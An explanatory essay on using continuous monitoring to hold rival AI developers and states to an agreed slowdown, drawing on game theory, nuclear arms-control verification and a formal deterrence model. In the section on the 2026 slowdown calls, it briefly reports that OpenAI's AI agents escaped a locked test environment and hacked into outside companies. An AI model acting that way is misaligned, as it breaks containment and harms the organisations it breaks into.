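# Continuous Monitoring as a Way to Coordinate Rival AI Developers and States

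## Why rivals who would both prefer to slow down may keep racing

Continuous monitoring is a proposed way for rival AI developers to hold one another to a shared limit. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable systems, and so do states, above all the United States and China. Many of the people involved say they would prefer everyone to go more slowly, but few are willing to slow down first. Proponents argue that if each party could continuously watch the others' development, each could slow down without worrying that a rival was secretly continuing at full speed.

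Competition between AI developers or states is a race when each party speeds up, or skimps on safety, because it fears that the others will. Restraint means any agreed limit on AI development, from a slower pace to a full pause. A race can happen even if nobody wants one, and a small table of numbers can show why.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In both, developers A and B each decide whether to restrain or race without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

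| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A restrains, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In both games, each side prefers joint restraint to joint racing and does worst if it restrains alone. The games differ in what A would do if it knew B was restraining. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race, because it values a lead at 4 and shared safety at 3. In the assurance game, those values are reversed, perhaps because the winner also faces the risks of what it built in a hurry, so A would restrain.

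Suppose A thinks B will choose restraint with probability p. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint earns A an average of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and racing earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Racing earns 1 more whatever p is, so A does better by racing however confident it is in B's restraint. In the assurance game, restraint earns 1 + 3p and racing earns 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half.

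The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If the lone restrainer's payoff is −5 instead of 1, perhaps because a state expects lasting military inferiority, A needs p to be above 7/8 rather than one half. More rivals make joint restraint harder still. If five competitors are each 90% likely to hold back, independently of one another, all five hold back only 59% of the time. Parties who sincerely prefer joint restraint can therefore end up racing because of fairly moderate doubts.

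Commentators usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the AI companies because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well, because it doesn't specify whether a company would cheat on a slowdown that it knew the others were keeping. The case for monitoring is quite different depending on the answer.

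Neither game covers a party that expects to win, which may prefer a race to mutual restraint. Such a party would have no reason to sign a limit, let alone open its data centres so that others can check compliance.

### What watching can change

Suppose A and B agree to cap the size of any training run. Monitoring is collecting evidence about what a party is doing, such as readings from power meters at its data centres. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the party has kept to the cap. Enforcement is what the other party does after finding a violation, such as cutting off chip sales or resuming racing. Monitoring is continuous if it covers an activity without interruption, whereas periodic inspection leaves gaps between visits.

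In the assurance game, a credible record of B's compliance provides most of what A needs to hold back, because it raises A's p. Promises are a poor way to raise p. If B has already decided to race, it still does better when A holds back (3 rather than 2), so B has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends, and A has a reason to discount the promise. A has less reason to discount readings from a meter that B cannot tamper with.

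Monitoring also limits the damage from misplaced trust. Suppose B attempts a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limit, during a twelve-month agreement in the version where holding back alone is worth −5. If A finds out after three months and starts racing too, A's payoff is −5 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest, an average of 0.25. If A attempted a breakout and B noticed equally fast, A would average 2.25 instead of 3. With these two averages in the earlier calculation, the confidence A needs that B will hold back falls from 7/8 to 1/2.

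In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence without a response achieves nothing, because A still prefers to race even when it is sure of B's restraint. If the other side does respond, with the same three-month delay, a lone racer gets 4 for three months and 2 for nine, an average of 2.5. This is less than the 3 from joint restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the delay were six months or longer, cheating would yield at least as much as complying.

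This arithmetic treats discovery as certain, but a proper model of deterrence would assign it a probability. It also assumes that a three-month lead is worth a quarter of a twelve-month one, which could be badly wrong. If a lead of a few weeks is enough to secure a permanent advantage, the averages matter little compared with whether rivals discover a breakout within the response window, the time between the start of the breakout and the point after which a response would come too late.

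### Training, and why compute is the easiest input to see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. To train one, a developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the network's predictions. Further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks well. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Afterwards, the developer runs copies of the model for customers or its own researchers.

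Data and algorithms, two of the main inputs to AI development, are easy to hide because they fit on a drive, and a person may be able to memorise an algorithm. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, is much harder to hide. Only a few firms can make the leading chips, which are housed in large buildings, and the biggest of these buildings draw hundreds of megawatts and have to get rid of the heat. An outsider can count chips and photograph buildings, but cannot as easily tell what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look much the same from outside as one running models for customers.

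### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The value of building continuous monitoring depends on whether the parties would really prefer joint restraint. In 2026, many people inside the companies said they would. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first leading developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

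A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had signed. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 by 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Their reason was the problem in the bad corner of the table, that no single company or country can slow things down alone.

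The think tank IFP assessed the letter's three claims. It judged that the first, that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, has empirical support, though the timing is uncertain. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028, and in a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. The other two claims, that automation would bring serious risks and that an option to pace is a good answer to them, rest more on qualitative argument. IFP also noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026.

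The disagreement over acceleration matters a great deal for monitoring. In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, capability jumps that are now rare would come every week or every day. A three-month detection delay, tolerable in the calculations above, would then span a dozen or more jumps, and the response window might close before anyone had read the evidence.

IFP uses "pacing" to mean something narrower than a general slowdown. Officials would name the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing capabilities more widely. This is probably easier to win support for than a pause, but it also looks harder to verify, because the developer's total compute need not change. Monitors would have to establish what the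 chips were being used for, not just how many there were.

The calls became more specific in early September, when state legislators behind three frontier AI safety laws urged all the frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). By the middle of the month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed these commitments and the proposed slowdown. Amodei argued for a slower pace in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

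Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the AI talks with China for the Trump administration, was less sympathetic to the companies. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, published that month in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported that he held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the laboratories could slow their research at any time. Strictly speaking, he is right that they could. OpenAI paused its own model training after the break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks reported by Axios. But the signatories' complaint is about the disadvantage of slowing down alone for a long time, and a short pause after an accident is weak evidence about that.

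These statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do because, as already noted, a company that meant to race would also want its rivals to believe it would hold back. They are somewhat better evidence of what the companies prefer. Executives who were confident of winning outright would seem to have little reason to ask Washington for tools that could one day bind them, although a company in the lead might welcome a limit that kept the companies in their current order.

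### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

There is much less to go on between the two governments. According to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Before the summit, Donald Trump said he expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He added that China took the same position.

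The visit nonetheless produced two agreements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. This was still unexplained seven weeks later, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

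Even a well-run incident channel would carry only what the sender decides to send, so it would not be monitoring in the sense that matters here. It could usefully stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but a government in the middle of a breakout would not use it.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their coming meeting in Shenzhen to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), stressed that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

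Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said that the two had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned verification in his reported remarks. It remains unconfirmed whether officials also held the November round of the dialogue as a separate session. Five days after the summit, the caption to an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round only as scheduled for November. IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare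 verification measures, which would go considerably further than anything the two governments have announced.

The governments may not be playing either of the two games. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. A government that thinks this way may prefer the race to any limit it could negotiate. Or it may prefer a limit but doubt that China would keep to it. In that case, it would probably behave much the same until it had a way to check China's compliance.

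For parties that prefer joint restraint to joint racing, the question is therefore whether continuous monitoring can make restraint the best choice for each of them. That depends on whether the others can detect a breakout and answer it within the response window. Even if monitoring works now, it may not keep working as research speeds up, because a detection delay that is safe today may be too long next year. Monitoring also costs money and exposes each party's commercial and military secrets to its rivals.

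## What makes monitoring continuous

Whether rivals discover a breakout in time depends on how often they look, where they look, how long they take to understand what they see, and who hears about it. Defining continuous monitoring as uninterrupted coverage addresses only how often they look, so a regime can meet that definition and still do little to keep a limit stable.

Coverage in time is the share of a period in which a violation would show up in someone's records. A tamper-proof power meter that logs every minute comes close to full coverage, while a satellite that passes overhead once a day covers far less. Coverage of sites is the share of the relevant places under observation. Perfect meters at nine data centres would not detect a violation at a tenth, so continuous monitoring of declared sites, the data centres that their owners have reported and opened to monitors, does not rule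 out a covert project elsewhere.

Delay is the time between an event and someone concluding that a violation has occurred. Who learns of that conclusion also matters. A rival can respond, but if only the violator's own government finds out, probably nothing happens, since that government may be sponsoring the violation.

Recording can be continuous while evaluation is only occasional. If a camera films a hall day and night but an analyst watches the footage once a month, coverage is complete, but detecting a violation can take a month plus however long the analyst needs. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, explains that the United States has judged treaties verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A continuous recording that nobody reviews until the next year doesn't meet that standard.

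Self-reporting and one-off evaluations resemble continuous monitoring, but each lacks part of it. Self-reporting can be constant, but the evidence comes from the party under suspicion. A one-off evaluation, such as a safety test before release, covers one model at one moment. The developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods for AI agreements (2026) considers this trick. (MIRI is a research institute that expects advanced AI, built under current conditions, to cause human extinction.) The developer could also start training a stronger model the day after the evaluation.

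Espionage can run without interruption, and governments practise it with or without a treaty, but its target has not consented and is free to hide. Under START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, both sides promised not to conceal their forces in ways that would impede verification by satellite. But satellites had left gaps before START. Woolf describes how American analysts estimated Soviet missile production from satellites that could not observe the factories at all times, and struggled to tell which vehicles were carrying missiles that the treaty would limit.

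### Starting the day after the inspectors leave

Suppose a breakout takes six months and the other side needs two months to respond. The response window is then four months. Inspectors visit once a year, on 1 January, and always recognise a breakout in progress.

The cheater chooses when to start, so it starts on 2 January, just after a visit, finishes in early July and has almost six months to clean up before the inspectors return. Even if they then find traces, they are eight months too late. Timely discovery requires a visit within the first four months. The chance of that would be one in three if the cheater started on a random day, but it is zero when the cheater knows the schedule and the gaps between visits are longer than four months.

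Visits every four months would solve this in theory, but a cheater who knew the dates could prepare for them. The standard methods of concealment listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, include "borrowing" nuclear material from another facility to replace the missing material while inspectors are present. An AI developer could save the state of a forbidden training run, use the chips for customer work until the inspectors left, and then resume the run, which seems much easier than moving plutonium.

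Unannounced visits remove both advantages if they are unpredictable. Exactly one surprise visit per calendar year is too predictable, because a cheater inspected in March knows that no one will return before January. The chance of a visit has to be the same every day, however recent the last one was. If inspectors then make λ visits a year on average, the probability of at least one visit within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is 1/3 for a four-month period.

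| Regime | Chance of discovery within four months, if the cheater picks the best starting date |
| --- | --- |
| One visit a year, known date | 0% |
| Visits every four months, known dates | 100% if the cheater cannot hide the breakout during a visit, 0% if it can |
| One unannounced visit a year on average | 28% |
| Three unannounced visits a year on average | 63% |
| Seven unannounced visits a year on average | 90% |
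| Unbroken recording, read once a year on a known date | 0% |
| Unbroken recording, read every month | 100% |

The last two rows make two strong assumptions, that the sensors capture the breakout and that the cheater cannot tamper with them. If both hold, permanent recording makes eventual discovery certain whenever the breakout starts, and hiding it for the length of a visit no longer works. But reading the record once a year reveals the breakout no sooner than an annual visit would. Late discovery may still deter a cheater who expects heavy punishment in January, but it has very little value if six months of secret work secures a permanent lead.

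Time spent on confirmation makes unannounced visits less effective. If analysts need two months to confirm a finding, only visits in the first two months help, and the chance that seven unannounced visits a year will include one early enough falls from 90% to 69%. Monthly reading still works, with a month to spare.

### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

The closest historical precedent for continuous monitoring is the US inspection post at the gate of a Russian missile factory, set up under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range. According to the official US history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant on the other's territory, 24 hours a day and 365 days a year,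 for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans began work at the missile assembly plant in the closed city of Votkinsk, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

Neither team could enter the plant it monitored. The inspectors watched the gates and patrolled the perimeter, which was enough because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful and is too big to carry out unnoticed.

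The Americans had the harder job because Votkinsk still produced a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The two missiles also travelled in similar canisters and railcars. However, the SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The inspectors could therefore weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also make a more intrusive check by looking into the open canister of a missile picked at random, which the Soviet side could not predict.

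The rival's own officers discovered events very soon after they happened. In March 1990, during a dispute about the X-ray scanner, Soviet officials sent railcars with missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors knew immediately. The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month. But the inspectors, who watched the gate constantly, had by then spent most of 20 months without the scanner, which Washington considered essential. During that time, they could see inside the canisters only by opening them.

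Coverage of sites was much less complete. A resident team at one plant in each country could not tell whether there was a second assembly line elsewhere. To check for one, the parties relied on satellites, other intelligence and short inspections of former missile bases.

The US General Accounting Office estimated that monitoring at the two plants cost the United States $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars. The Congressional Budget Office had expected $30–50 million. The lower estimate left out intelligence and much of the pay of military staff, but was still about ten times the cost of a year's short inspections under the treaty. It was small compared with the price of the missiles. It is less clear that the extra assurance justified the higher cost, particularly as neither side had much reason to cheat by then.

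The INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, which separately allowed monitoring at factory gates, and left when that treaty expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, signed in April 2010, did not allow continuous monitoring at factory gates.

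Woolf gives two reasons, the wish for a cheaper and simpler regime and a steep fall in Russian output, from dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s to six or seven. One inspector called the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect. Russia objected that the arrangement had become one-sided. In RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), a source close to the negotiations pointed out that Russian inspectors had not watched an American plant since 2001.

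American officials blamed each other for the loss of the inspectors at Votkinsk. The Washington Times (2009) reported that members of the Obama administration told Congress they were stuck with a deal made under George W. Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had been the responsible official under Bush, replied that her proposal left out Votkinsk because it would not have limited missiles, so nobody would have needed to count them. She thought the new administration, which did want to limit missiles, should have kept the inspectors. Republican critics added that satellites cannot count mobile missiles.

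DeSutter's point that what a regime has to watch follows from what the treaty limits seems right, if incomplete. The argument from low output is also reasonable, but American officials were confident of their figures partly because their inspectors had spent two decades counting missiles at the gate. That confidence would weaken every year after the inspectors left.

New START relied on notices instead. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, and again when it arrived, so that satellites could observe it at the right moment. Serial numbers let inspectors check later that each missile was where it should be. This was self-reporting with a good check on it, but it still depended on Russia sending the reports. Russia stopped sending them when it suspended its participation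 in 2023, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts, and the treaty has since expired.

### Cameras, seals and continuity of knowledge

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, works at too large a scale for resident teams. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2023. That is about eleven days per location, so instruments have to cover most of the remaining time.

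Seals and cameras preserve "continuity of knowledge" between inspections. Inspectors measure the nuclear material in a container, seal the container and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows nothing odd, they can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable without interruption and logs every opening. At some plants, unattended radiation detectors count spent fuel bundles as they leave the reactor. The equipment also sends data on its own condition, so that the agency can notice a failure or attempted tampering in time to respond.

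A broken seal is not in itself a violation, because someone may have knocked it off by accident or removed it in an emergency. The IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material again, which can repair the gap in the record as long as the material is still there and inspectors can reach it. In Iran, inspectors mostly could not reach it, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency no longer knew how much enriched uranium the country had or where it was.

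The agency has also set figures for how much material matters and how fast it must notice a loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. "Conversion time" is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. In its 2001 glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA says detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it sets timeliness goals that determine how often inspectors visit.

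| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Every goal is at least as long as the upper estimate of conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a check could have finished parts about three weeks before the next one. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, so inspectors would have somewhat more time than the table indicates. Still, the regime most often cited as a model does not guarantee that inspectors would detect the fastest breakout before the parts are finished.

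It also does not guarantee that every diversion will be caught. In 2001, when the agency planned which items to measure, it used a detection probability of 90% where it wanted high assurance and 20% where low assurance was enough. It usually set the chance of a false alarm about missing material at 5% or less, to limit the number of innocent discrepancies inspectors had to investigate.

Recording and evaluation are quite separate in the IAEA's system. The agency has specialised software for reviewing footage, and some equipment sends data to its offices if the state agrees. It usually sends the inspected state a formal statement of an inspection's results within 60 days, and it reviews its conclusions about each state once a year. Inspectors may notice a problem long before they write it up. The same separation applies to news reports and other public sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools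 to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects these items twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day curating it and use the results for annual reviews.

For some processes the agency has closed most of the gap. A near-real-time system automatically compares the events an operator declares with those sensors register. An irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel, may go ahead only after the system confirms to the operator that the two match. This would be attractive for AI as well, because a developer could be made to wait for a match before starting a large training run, and monitors would not have to catch up with one already under way.

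The agency can also save effort by combining self-reports with surprise visits. A fuel plant, for example, files a daily report of its receipts, stocks and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice to compare the latest report with the material in the plant. Since the operator has to file before it knows whether anyone is coming, it cannot tailor the report to the visit.

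The agency receives the evidence, keeps confidential information to itself, and reports its conclusions to governments. At Votkinsk, by contrast, American officers saw the railcars firsthand. An intermediary protects more secrets, but each rival has to trust it and wait for its conclusions.

### How much carries over to AI

Like nuclear plants, frontier training depends on bulky equipment at a small number of sites. According to MIRI, inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately with existing technology. Krawec, who looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the nuclear agency's tools, suggests hardware inventories modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states submit. She rates their feasibility as low for now because no body has the authority to demand them, but a treaty could remove this political obstacle.

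Software is a more serious difficulty. Nuclear accounting works because material is conserved, so whatever enters a plant must still be there, have left through a known exit or be missing. But if someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and the inventory still balances. Watching a facility's gate also fails, because monitors can count the chips going in, but the trained model leaves over a network cable along with ordinary traffic. Monitors therefore have a better chance of stopping a forbidden model before or during training than of tracking it afterwards.

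Civilian use complicates monitoring of both nuclear technology and AI, since most of the plants that the IAEA monitors exist for peaceful purposes. But a power reactor's fuel needs months of further processing before it could go into a weapon. Most chips that run AI models for customers can also train new ones, as MIRI notes, and switching them to training requires no new factory. The inspectors at Votkinsk could settle an ambiguous case by measuring a missile or opening its canister, but a comparable inspection of a data centre would mean looking at customers' data and the developer's code.

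Close monitoring of the largest data centres would also encourage a cheater to spread its training over many smaller ones. Inspectors under the INF Treaty permanently monitored one plant on each side, while the IAEA covers about 1,300 locations. An AI regime could start closer to the INF's scale, but it might have to cover more sites if training across distant data centres became practical.

AI also has no obvious counterpart to 8 kilograms of plutonium. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad aims for AI into concrete, checkable claims, and a compute cap is probably the simplest such claim. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a cap that blocks a dangerous model this year may permit an equally capable one next year. The agency's significant quantities and conversion times were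 the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its equivalents far more often, and review its records sooner each time the response window shrank.

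## When the risk of being caught makes restraint worthwhile

Like the inspectors at Votkinsk and the IAEA, an AI inspectorate could not promise to catch every violation, but that may matter less than it seems. A government considering a breakout has to weigh what it would gain if nobody noticed in time against what it would lose if somebody did, and even fairly patchy monitoring can make the attempt not worth the risk.

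The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a formal argument about two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. It has five premises:

1. Each country prefers joint restraint to an open race.
2. Each would do better still by breaking out in secret while the other held back.
3. Monitoring gives the other country some chance of finding out within the response window.
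4. A country that finds out in time resumes development, so the violator gets an ordinary race instead of a lead.
5. Monitoring costs each country less than it gains from joint restraint.

If the chance of discovery is also high enough, a country that expects its rival to comply does best by complying itself. Gan works out how high that chance has to be and whether the two countries would pay to make it that high.

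### What each outcome is worth

The country that is ahead, the leader, proposes a level of monitoring, and the other country, the follower, accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance, without seeing the other's choice.

In Gan's model, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. A country that breaks out successfully gains all of the control, while a joint pause or an open race gives each country half of it, worth 2. A catastrophe would leave a country with neither survival nor control. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

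| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Calculation | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not answer in time | T | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | C | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance | R | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | S | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The order T > C > R > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Each would get 1.5 more if both showed restraint than if both raced. Of that, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from avoided development costs.

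These numbers are illustrative. Gan did not estimate them for the United States, China or anyone else, and acknowledges that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. The numbers help show how the argument works and which assumptions it is sensitive to.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings per month that a regime would produce against an ongoing violation. Gan assumes findings occur at random and are equally likely in every week of the breakout. The probability of at least one finding within a response window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw), the same formula as for unannounced visits.

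Suppose a country breaks out while its rival complies. With probability e^(−mw) it gets away with it and earns T. Otherwise the rival resumes development and the violator earns R. Complying earns C for certain, so it is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Subtracting R from both sides gives C − R ≥ e^(−mw) × (T − R). Taking logarithms then gives the deterrence condition:

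m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The cost of monitoring drops out because the country bears it whether or not it attempts a breakout. Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. It would be zero if a successful breakout were worth no more than cooperation, and it grows as the gap between T and C widens. For a given temptation, halving the window doubles the intensity needed.

With the payoffs in the table, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan gives both countries a window of 12 months at the start of the pause (the follower's window shrinks later, as its compute grows). Deterrence therefore needs about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of discovery within the window. The average wait for a finding would be 31 months, more than twice the length of the window.

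Even a surprisingly low chance of being caught can make restraint worthwhile. A cheater gains an extra 0.7 if it goes undetected but loses 1.5, the difference between cooperation and a race, if it is caught. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

A single value of m is a big simplification. Meters at declared sites might expose a forbidden training run there within days, so a sensible cheater would avoid those sites. The relevant value of m is the one for the breakout that monitors are least likely to find, probably a covert project that only satellites or spies could detect. Adding sensors at declared sites raises that value only if it leaves the cheater with worse places to hide.

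### How much the countries would pay for

Each country pays an amount η per unit of monitoring intensity. It accepts the agreement only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as racing after that cost, so C − ηm ≥ R. This is the participation condition, and it puts a ceiling on monitoring:

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, which makes the ceiling 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence requires only 0.032, so an agreement is possible.

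| Findings per month | Chance of discovery within 12 months | Cost to each country | Value of joint restraint after that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.032, the least that deters | 32% | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 0.045 | 42% | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| 0.056, the most both would pay for | 49% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.192 | 90% | 5.18 | −2.68 |

Only a narrow range of monitoring intensities satisfies both conditions. Even the cheapest regime that deters uses up more than half of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost twice as much, no intensity would satisfy both conditions, and the countries would race from the start. Gan counts only resources as a cost, so any secrets that monitoring exposed would reduce the gain further.

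The length of the window matters just as much. At the baseline cost, the two conditions meet when the window is 6.89 months long, and with a shorter window there is no agreement. If a country needed time to restart its own training after a finding, that delay would use up part of the window, which has only about five months to spare at the start of the pause.

The follower's 12 months also depend on it being well behind. In Gan's main example, it trails by six months and has much less compute. It makes most of its progress by picking up ideas from the leader, and has fewer left to pick up as it catches up. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for.

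### A breakout at the threshold would usually succeed

Gan states explicitly that if the chance of discovering a breakout in time is 32%, the breakout has a 68% chance of succeeding. This is probably the result that would worry a defence ministry most. A 32% chance of timely discovery would hardly have met the American standard for a verifiable arms treaty.

This is consistent because deterrence and protection are different goals. If the rival has the payoffs in the table and calculates correctly, it never attempts the breakout, so the 68% figure doesn't matter. The figure does matter if the rival values control more than anyone thought, overestimates its ability to hide, or has a leader who likes taking risks. Monitoring at the threshold offers little protection against such a rival.

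A government that wants protection can set a limit, β, on the probability of a successful breakout. It then needs a monitoring intensity of at least ln(1/β)/w. For a 10% limit and a 12-month window, that is 0.192 findings a month, which is six times the deterrence threshold and over three times what the countries would pay for. They would agree to it only if the cost per unit of monitoring fell from 27 to below 8.

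With these numbers, the countries can deter each other but cannot protect themselves. Whether deterrence is enough depends on how much each country trusts its own understanding of the other's motives. That trust is a strange basis for an agreement between rivals, although nuclear deterrence relies on it too.

### The older theory of inspection

Researchers have studied bets of this kind since the 1960s as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows a rule it might gain by breaking. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to early work on arms control and disarmament, and survey later applications in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

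*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example from ticket control on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and checking one passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors never checked, nobody would pay, and if everybody paid, checking would waste money. In equilibrium both sides therefore randomise, and some cheating always remains. Inspectors check 5% of passengers, the fare divided by the fine, which makes paying and dodging equally expensive on average. Passengers dodge 2.5% of the time, the cost of a check divided by the fine, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

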